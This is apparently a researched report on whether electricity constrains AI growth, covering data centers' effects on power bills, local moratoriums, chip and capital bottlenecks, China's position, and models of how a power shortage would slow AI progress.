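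With 2023 weather, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in those months. A home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $20 more a month. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new power lines cause the rest. With other years' weather, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Building only a quarter of the announced data centers would cut the wholesale part of the price increase by about 40%, from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents. Letting developers put gas plants next to the data centers would reduce the total increase to 0.92 cents, mainly by lowering wholesale prices.

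Location matters even more for whether the grid can deliver the power at all. If 5 GW of data centers connected at Houston and nobody built anything else, the modeled shortfall would be only 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the six months. At Childress, a small town in the north of the state, the same data centers would go without 18,700 gigawatt-hours, most of what they need.

If data centers paid no share of the charges for power lines, the increase for households would be 1.87 cents. This could be a problem for flexible data centers because Texas divides these charges according to how much customers use at peak times. A data center that switches off at the peak frees room on the grid but can also shift more of the bill to households.

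Watten and colleagues found that data centers lowered prices, while Zhou and colleagues expect them to raise prices. The findings are compatible because the first study covers a decade in which the US grid had plenty of spare capacity and data centers added about 21 GW nationwide. The second considers a single state where data centers would add almost twice as much by 2030.

### The dispute over PJM's capacity prices

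The best evidence that data centers are already raising bills comes from PJM, which estimates how much capacity it will need in a future year and holds an auction to buy it. Power plants offer capacity at different prices, but all the winners in an area receive the same price. If forecast demand rises and few new plants enter, existing plants receive the higher price too.

The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), and the estimates of prices without a cap come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The last column spreads the actual price evenly over every hour of the day, for a user with steady demand, such as a data center.

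| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Estimated price without the cap | Cost per kWh for a steady user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | – | 0.1 cents |
| 2025 | $269.92 | – | 1.1 cents |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 1.4 cents |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 1.4 cents |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 1.4 cents |

The study by Watten and colleagues ends in 2024, so it could not have detected the first large increase, which took effect in June 2025. Households usually pay more per kilowatt-hour for capacity than data centers do, because households use much more electricity at peak times than on average.

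In its latest auction, on July 14, 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at the highest price allowed, but its total capacity was still 6,831 MW below its requirement (PJM, 2026). Only about 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades, according to Utility Dive. Developers hesitate to build because nobody knows how many data centers will open and PJM keeps changing its market rules, according to New Jersey's investigation. Grid queues and equipment shortages would delay new plants anyway. For now, the high prices mostly transfer money from customers to the owners of existing plants.

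PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, blames data centers for $6.3 billion of the cost of the July auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Most of this cost comes from forecast demand rather than electricity that data centers already use. Utility Dive reports that the monitor linked $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. If those data centers never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

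Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Full of Cold Air* that bills in the region have risen by about 20% mainly because of how PJM itself designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its energy model to clients and tracks data centers' orders for power equipment, so it has some interest in the industry's growth. Both explanations could be partly right, since $12 billion is much less than the auctions cost in those years, and a badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into a very large rise in price.

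It is easy to blame data centers for too much of the rise in wholesale power costs in 2026. *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, a Substack article, says that PJM's wholesale costs surged 76% in early 2026. By late August, the market monitor had counted $56.7 billion of costs for the year so far, up 46% from a year earlier, and attributed 9% of the total, about $5 billion, to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Even if none of that $5 billion had existed a year earlier, it would explain less than a third of the $18 billion increase. January's severe cold, which pushed up gas prices, was probably an important cause of the early surge.

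In November, the monitor and the states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction planned for December until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Removing them would protect households from paying for data centers that may never open, but PJM would then buy too little capacity for the ones that do, unless their supply came from elsewhere. PJM has proposed a separate auction for new plants to provide that supply, but says the plan will work only if states keep the costs away from ordinary customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

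### Making data centers pay

AI companies could afford to pay these costs themselves. If PJM's existing data centers, which draw about 11,000 MW, paid the entire $6.3 billion, the cost would be about $570,000 a year per megawatt, or 5% of what an AI cloud company earns from a megawatt. The cost per megawatt would be lower if the data centers in the forecast opened and paid their share.

Some states have created special rates for large users. AEP Ohio, for example, requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a utility builds lines for a 500 MW data center that ends up using only 100 MW. Under an ordinary rate, the data center might pay for only 100 MW of capacity, leaving other customers to pay for the rest. With the minimum payment, it pays for 425 MW. Virginia has a similar rule, and Watten and colleagues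 list Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have sought minimum bills or long contracts. The drop in requests to AEP Ohio from 30 GW to 13 GW suggests that these rules also discourage speculative requests, so they may help the data centers that companies seriously intend to build.

The federal government has relied mostly on promises. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment that large operators will pay for the power plants and grid equipment their projects need. In July, the White House extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers, and said it now covered 80% of the electricity delivered to homes and businesses. That same week, a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that, according to HEC Paris, would require state utility commissions to consider ways of making data centers pay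 their own costs, which is much weaker than requiring the data centers to pay.

Even a company that pays for every line and transformer it needs can raise its neighbors' bills, because its demand raises the wholesale price of electricity. In the Texas study, higher wholesale prices cause about two-thirds of the increase in bills. To prevent this, the company would have to add new generation at about the same time as its data center. It would then have to wait for turbines or build more solar power and batteries, so protecting other customers partly conflicts with building quickly. Watten and colleagues point out that regulators can avoid price increases by delaying data centers' connections.

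### Moratoriums

Opponents of data centers have had far more success with local governments than with states. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. These range from new regulations to complete bans. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

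*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter controls on data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4, 2026. In a Gallup poll, about 70% of Americans opposed having a data center in their area. In an earlier YouGov poll, more than two-thirds expected a local data center to raise electricity prices, according to Fortune (2026).

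Many local pauses are short or block few projects, if any. Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" in November but had no applications for any. Marshalltown, Iowa, paused applications for four months. In Memphis, where xAI's turbines had caused much anger, the council rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 tie but approved a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. A few measures have stopped planned projects. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86% to 14%, and that at least one data center there was almost ready for construction.

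State governments have been more cautious. Fourteen legislatures have considered restrictions, and Maine's passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. New York became the first state with a moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a temporary halt to new data centers that need more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In early December, a bill with strict permanent regulations was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Campaigners in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need 25 MW or more, according to MultiState.

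Lower bills would probably not satisfy all the opponents. Officials from Boise and Memphis also mentioned water, noise and emissions, which special electricity rates don't address. Building gas plants at the data center keeps the new demand off the public grid, but it could make these complaints worse by exposing people nearby to noise and exhaust.

### What happened in Ireland

Ireland, a major data center market, has restricted new grid connections for data centers for several years. In November 2021 the country's energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in a crowded part of the grid, and whether it could generate or store its own power or cut its use when supplies were short. The grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped offering data centers new connections around Dublin, where most of the country's data centers are, and expected this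 to last until about 2028.

Electricity use by data centers kept growing for years because companies that already had connection agreements could finish their buildings and add servers. According to the Central Statistics Office, it rose by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. By then it was about 73% higher than in 2021. We would expect this slowdown from a rule that blocks only new connections, although weaker demand for computing in Ireland could also have contributed.

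In December 2025, the regulator replaced the restrictions with a policy that allows new data centers if they have generation or storage that can match their full demand. Over time, they must also cover 80% of their annual use with new renewable power in Ireland. The long pause probably moved many projects to other countries instead of preventing them, but relocating is much harder when many places impose restrictions at once.

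### How much building has opposition stopped?

Nobody has a reliable national total for the gigawatts affected by local restrictions. Counting the restrictions doesn't provide one, because a ban in a town with no applications counts the same as one that stops a 1 GW campus. The largest single restriction is New York's moratorium. Large users in the state, including some that are not data centers, were seeking connections for more than 12 GW. If only a quarter of that would ever have been built, as Uptime Institute's forecast for large data centers suggests, a rough upper limit for the moratorium's effect is about 3 GW, or 4% to 6% of the 49 to 78 GW that US data centers might add by 2030. The moratorium is temporary, and some of the projects could go to other states.

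Including the local bans, opposition has probably stopped or seriously delayed several gigawatts of capacity so far. This is a guess and could be too low, because developers may quietly avoid places where they expect a fight. Even so, much more capacity is waiting for grid connections and equipment. As in Ireland, the measures passed in 2026 will have most of their effect later, because the data centers opening now got their permits before the backlash.

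The effect of future moratoriums depends mostly on which states adopt them. A moratorium in New York or California would matter little because few developers want to build there. In Darmouni and colleagues' model, moving 20% of planned demand from other regions to those two states raises data centers' electricity bills by about 40%. A moratorium in Texas or Virginia would be far more serious because many planned projects are there, and the states that still allowed construction would have to find room for them on their own grids. The model also predicts some of the largest price increases in Texas and Virginia, so voters there may have the strongest reasons to demand a moratorium.

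## Is electricity a tighter limit than chips or money?

A company that wants more compute needs chips, electricity and money, and it may be short of all three at once. We can look for the tightest limit by checking what goes unused. If chips sit in storage because no site has power for them, the limit is electricity. If a data center has power and cooling but many empty racks, the limit is chips. If companies cancel orders for both chips and power, they have probably run out of money or no longer expect customers to pay for the compute.

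These signs can be hard to interpret. Amazon usually buys servers only "a few months" before a data center opens, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026). If the grid connection is late, Amazon can postpone the order, so a power shortage would leave no idle chips. Chips can also sit in storage when power is available, because electricians haven't finished the building.

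A data center can also increase its compute without more power by switching to more efficient chips. If each chip accounts for twice its rated power, a 280 MW data center can run about 200,000 H100s or 100,000 Blackwell Ultras. A Blackwell Ultra does about 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H100, so replacing the H100s would add 25% to the site's compute with the same electricity. Bryant notes that the research group BloombergNEF sees such replacements as one way to get by while new sites wait for power. A company with enough money and chips can therefore partly make up for a shortage of power, though it would have to retire chips that still work.

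### Chips that companies could not plug in

The best-known report of idle chips comes from Microsoft. In a podcast at the end of October 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He said the problem was a lack of "warm shells" (buildings that already have power and cooling), not the supply of chips.

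Nadella's admission is better evidence than most complaints about electricity, because admitting that it bought expensive equipment it can't use embarrasses a company. But he did not say how many chips were idle or for how long. He also said it was hard to finish buildings quickly enough near a source of power, so construction may have caused some of the delay.

By October 2026 some analysts expected the problem to spread. Morgan Stanley wrote in a report quoted by Bryant that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". The bank expects US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips it expects manufacturers to sell. If new supply follows the middle case and AI keeps growing rapidly, the shortfall in 2030 would be similar, at 23 GW of the 78 GW needed. Both figures are forecasts, and a shortage this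 large would probably lead companies to order fewer chips rather than store chips they can't run.

Microsoft also pulled out of a project with the British cloud company Nscale because of a problem with grid access, according to *Microsoft's 23,040-Chip Data Center Stalled on a Power Problem* (Lango, 2026), an article on a stock-picking site. If the project's 23,040 chips were Blackwell Ultras, they would have needed only about 65 MW. Microsoft could easily have afforded that much electricity, so this looks like a local shortage rather than a problem of price. Microsoft may have found another site for the chips, so the withdrawal doesn't show that any compute was lost.

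Other executives disagree about what is scarce. Stan (2026), in *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour*, describes a panel in New Delhi on October 13 at which the heads of several companies that build, fund or run data centers said the bottleneck was electricity and skilled workers. Abhijit Dubey of NTT Data said that an American electrician now earns about $200,000, that the right equipment can take 42 weeks to arrive, and that capital is not an issue. A day earlier, the chief executive of Broadcom, which sells AI chips, had said that capital might be the biggest constraint. Neither man said that what his own company supplies was scarce.

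Many delayed projects are far from ready for chips. Bryant cites the market research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October. Lack of power may be one reason, but developers also lacked workers, equipment and permits. Almost half of the planned US capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data center.

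### The case for electricity

The think tank CSIS made the strongest version of the argument in 2025, calling electricity the binding constraint on American computing capacity and access to advanced chips "a secondary concern". It pointed out that developers choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power, and care much less about its price. It also argued that the country has "effectively no 'spare capacity'", so each new gigawatt of data centers needs another gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Since new gas plants take years to come online, the growth of the power supply would determine how fast AI can grow.

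Developers' hunt for fast power shows that it is scarce, but chips could be scarce too, since a company that has already reserved its chips will naturally worry most about where to put them. CSIS says that the largest cloud companies can't power the chips they own, but it gives no number. The claim about spare capacity is too strong if data centers can cut their use at peak times. CSIS also cites a SemiAnalysis count of more than 80 GW of US data center capacity that could open by 2030, so AI computing could grow quickly even if electricity is the tightest limit.

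An early version of the argument circulated online in June 2024. It assumed that American companies would install an average of 5 million H100s a year from 2024 to 2026, each needing 2 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling:

*5 million chips × 3 years × 2 kW = 30 GW*

That was 6% of average US generation. A gas plant takes two or three years to build, so power companies would have had to start about 30 GW of new plants in January 2024 to avoid a shortfall by the end of 2026.

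The demand forecast was good. American AI chips probably needed about 22 GW by the end of 2025, and at close to their recent growth rate they would have passed 30 GW in 2026. But power companies did not start 30 GW of plants that January, and AI companies still found electricity for most of their chips. Critics of the estimate had pointed out that US power plants could generate over 1,000 GW but averaged only about 500. AI companies were also willing to bring their own generators.

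More recent supporters of the argument tend to describe a local shortage. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* says that anyone with enough money can now buy compute, and that electricity is the new limit. But the experts it quotes are more careful. Sampsa Samila, of IESE Business School in Barcelona, says that energy is not scarce overall, but that dependable power is hard to get "at the right place and the right time".

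### The evidence on chips

If electricity were preventing companies from using more chips, we would expect chip sales to level off, but they haven't yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google. Their combined computing power was equal to that of 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom had shipped in the previous quarter.

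Buyers could still be making a mistake, and some of these chips may end up in storage. Bryant warns that investors' forecasts of chip sales could be too optimistic if construction doesn't speed up. But companies that had been unable to plug in their chips since 2025 would have had plenty of time to cut their orders.

Chips are scarce too, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many manufacturers can make. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it is sold out into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the newsletter Second Order by TKN. That shows a shortage of compute, but the cause could be a lack of chips, power or finished buildings.

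Another way to compare the shortages is by how much extra buyers pay for each input. One megawatt can run about 360 Blackwell Ultras. If Nvidia makes a gross profit of $30,000 on each, as in the earlier example of a $40,000 chip, the buyer pays almost $11 million per megawatt above the cost of making the chips. If small on-site turbines are paid off over five years, their power costs about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour more than American data centers usually pay, or about $1 million per megawatt over that period. Even if maintenance doubled that amount, buyers would be paying over five times as much extra for the chips.

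This comparison probably exaggerates how scarce chips are relative to power. Nvidia's gross profit has to pay for research, and would be high even without a shortage because Nvidia has few serious competitors. A shortage of grid connections mostly causes long waits instead of high prices. Still, a developer who can get turbines pays a fairly small premium for power, while every buyer of Nvidia's chips pays a large one.

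### The evidence on money

Money does not yet seem to be the main limit, because companies have not cancelled orders for chips and power on a large scale. It is getting tighter, though. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*, Amazon reported free cash flow (cash from operations left after investment) of minus $42.4 billion in October 2026. Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value after investors saw how much it was spending. But Amazon did not cut its investment plans for the year, and AWS's revenue grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

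Weaker companies depend more on outside investors. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI. Google, Microsoft & Oracle* that Oracle has capped its AI fundraising, which pleased its shareholders. Stan reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has counted 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which companies fund an AI firm that promises to buy from them. The deals put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into weaker AI firms, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If demand for AI fell, the companies funding these deals could lose both their investments and their customers' orders.

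A shortage of power can also lead to a shortage of money. While a developer waits for a connection, it pays interest on land, buildings and equipment that earn nothing. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract under which Nscale will supply compute to Anthropic. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract without penalty. Lenders who worry that power will arrive late will charge the developer more or refuse to lend. If the project then fails, an outsider might blame finance rather than power.

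### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has fared

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) is the most thorough attempt to compare these limits. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach 2 × 10^29 calculations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

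| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (calculations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at many linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because each step of training has to finish before the next can start. Signals take time to travel between chips, so a run of a few months can fit only a limited number of steps.

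Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

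Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. It expected other computing to use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the largest share had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for training, it would have about 8 GW for training, slightly more than it needed.

The supply forecast was much too low. Growth from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 would have meant only about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025, or at most 9 GW with cooling, which the study's figures leave out. American AI chips needed about 22 GW by then, and probably reached the study's 2030 figure around four years early. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected. AI companies found more power than those forecasts allowed for, which is a good reason to be skeptical of similar ceilings now.

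The chip forecast has been more accurate. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100%. If the average chip's performance has improved by 40% a year, the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power means the number of chips has grown by about 80% a year, in the upper part of that range. The limits from data and delay are still untested, because even the lowest would allow a training run more than a hundred times larger than companies' recent runs of around 10^26 calculations.

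The study may still be right that electricity will become a larger share of the cost of compute than it is now, if chip prices fall as it expected. It estimated that paying for its own gas plants with carbon capture would add 20% to the cost of a company's chips. By 2030, it expected a dollar spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing, with each calculation needing a quarter of the power. Each dollar of chips would then need twice as much power, and the extra cost would rise to 40%. Without carbon capture, the figures are less than 12% and 24%.

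Epoch AI has since become less worried about electricity. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, in April 2025 it thought power was more likely than chips or capital to hold back the leading AI supercomputer of 2030, which would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW if trends continued. Later that year, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* listed shortages of "chips or energy" as one possible cause of a slowdown, alongside nervous investors and strict regulation. By December, Epoch AI researchers were arguing that most people overestimate the power problem.

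The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that energy probably won't prevent compute from growing this decade. Even if that is right, a shortage could still delay many data centers by a year, and compute could grow quickly but more slowly than it would have with more electricity.

### China has more electricity but fewer chips

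*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the US total. About two-thirds of that will be renewable, so it will produce less energy than 1,500 GW of coal or nuclear plants. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will have far more computing power than the rest of the world. Both run or rent huge data centers in the United States and would benefit if the government made it easier to build power plants there.

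So far, China's electricity has not given it a lead in compute. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity, according to the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a large site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's leading AI chip company. They estimated the site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that its computing capacity equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined closely seem likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

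The reason is a lack of good chips. US export controls keep China from buying the most advanced ones, and Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

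Horinger may even have powered racks with no chips in them. The four buildings that Cottier and Bye examined have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that they will use only 216 MW once all four are running, because it assumes that 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development area. A chip shortage would explain empty racks, but Huawei could also be filling the buildings gradually.

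China's plentiful electricity helps it use less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for as much computing as one H100 provides, while a data center full of Blackwell Ultras needs about 1.1, including cooling. If China matched all the American AI chips in use at the end of 2025 but needed twice as much electricity, it would use 44 GW instead of 22 GW. Running nonstop, that would take 385 TWh a year, or 3.6% of China's 2025 generation. The American chips would use 4.4% of US generation.

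The comparison shows that a country can't turn abundant electricity into AI without chips. Power can still be the tighter limit in Virginia, even if chips are the limit in Inner Mongolia, because the United States has far more chips to plug in. China's chip shortage might also ease if American export policy changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would need around 4 GW, and China plans to add an average of 300 GW of generating capacity a year.

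## If electricity ran short, how much would AI progress slow?

A power shortage limits how many chips companies can run, but AI can still improve if chips do more work per unit of energy or if better software gets more out of each calculation. Researchers combine these gains in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computing that would give the same result with older software. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the gains from better hardware per dollar (1.5), higher spending (2.5) and better software (3), then round down. To study a shortage of electricity, we can replace money with power:

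*growth in effective compute = growth in power × growth in calculations per joule × growth in software efficiency*

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second.

### If power stopped growing

Chips do about 40% more calculations per joule each year. Better software lets developers reach a given level of ability with about a third as much compute each year, which multiplies effective compute by 3. Growth in power is less certain. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centers in 2025 was 50%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which would take 2.4 times as much power each year. A doubling lies between the two:

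*2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4*

At that rate, effective compute doubles every 3.9 months. If AI's power supply stopped growing while chips and software kept improving, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3), but each doubling would take 5.8 months, about 50% longer.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they assume that investment, rather than power, stops growing. Better chips and software would still cut the computing cost of a given task by at least a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 or less in six years.

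The gain from chips could be smaller than 40%, because owners with a fixed power supply have to retire old chips to make room for new ones. If they replaced the oldest fifth of their capacity each year, their compute would grow by only about a quarter in the first year. Some generations of chips also improve less than the trend. At the same numerical precision, the Blackwell Ultra's gain over the H100 is only about 25%. If chips improved by 10% a year, effective compute would double every seven months after power stopped growing.

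Software matters more, and estimates of its progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If the highest is right, halting power growth would lengthen each doubling by only about a quarter.

### Can software improve without more compute?

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so nobody has measured how fast software improves when compute stays flat. Developers find better training methods largely by trying them out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

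Some improvements also help only at large scale. One study found that software for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Without more power, companies could discover methods that would help in larger training runs but be unable to carry out those runs.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this dependence with a standard model from the economics of innovation:

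*rate of software improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here A is the efficiency of the software and E is the compute available for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as software improves. The growth rate of software efficiency eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stops growing, software progress gradually slows to a stop.

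The table applies this to a halt in power growth. In the last row, software depends entirely on experimental compute, which still grows 40% a year because of better chips. The third row follows an appendix to the paper in giving researchers about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. It assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing 60% a year, as OpenAI's staff has.

| | Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
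|---|---|---|---|
| Power doubles each year | 3-fold | 8.4-fold | 3.9 months |
| Power stops, software unaffected | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Power stops, software depends partly on compute | 2-fold | 2.9-fold | 7.9 months |
| Power stops, software depends entirely on compute | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 12 months |

So even in the worst case AI keeps improving, at a third of its previous rate.

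A complete halt is also much worse than the shortages that seem plausible for 2030. American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030, which implies growth of 35% a year from the end of 2025. If all the new supply went to AI, these data centers would have 77 GW in the middle supply case and 47 GW in the cautious one. If software still improved threefold a year regardless of compute, American AI would be about two months behind schedule in the middle case and five months in the cautious one. If software progress depended entirely on compute, the delays would be about 5 and 14 months.

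### The slowdown forecast

Effective compute is hard to relate to what AI can do, so Whitfill and colleagues forecast a more concrete measure, the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

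Whitfill and colleagues show that if compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, and software depends on compute, then the two growth rates are proportional. Halving compute growth would therefore halve time-horizon growth. Including researchers makes the reduction in time-horizon growth 45% instead of 50%.

One part of the model was tested on two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. If that part is right, a given percentage increase in compute should always lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage. This held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. The test offers only modest support because it covered just two families.

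The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With slower compute growth, it would reach that level in 2033, and it would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest models hint, the delay for even week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

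The projected slowdown comes from spending rather than electricity, but a power shortage would have the same effect in the model. The model leaves out the possibility that AI does enough of the research to make up for scarce compute, as its authors acknowledge.

Progress since then has been much faster than the forecast's starting trend. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period and about every 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Errors in timing the human testers probably don't explain the speed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the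 doubling time changed by no more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

This counts against strict proportionality, though it does not refute the prediction of a slowdown after 2028. Compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year to match the fast pace of progress, but the world's AI computing capacity has grown only about a third as fast. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, may explain some of the difference. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but it had not ended by November.

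At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, before a power shortage in 2028 could delay them. A month of work is about 170 hours, so a model with a 27-hour horizon is 2.7 doublings away. If power had stopped growing in November 2026 and software progress depended entirely on compute, each doubling would take 11 months and models would reach a one-month horizon in about April 2029.

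### When AI does the research

If AI can speed up AI research enough, progress could continue or even accelerate without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better software makes models more capable, and more capable models find further improvements to the software. They work out when progress would accelerate even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed:

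*return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1*

They put the first term at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. To sustain the same pace of progress, that seven-point gain has to triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

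The actual gain seems to have been lower. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A year later, Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If we accept the engineers' answer, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, research effort grew by about 9% per point. At that rate, seven more points would not quite double it, and progress with fixed compute would gradually slow. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so each point may now add more.

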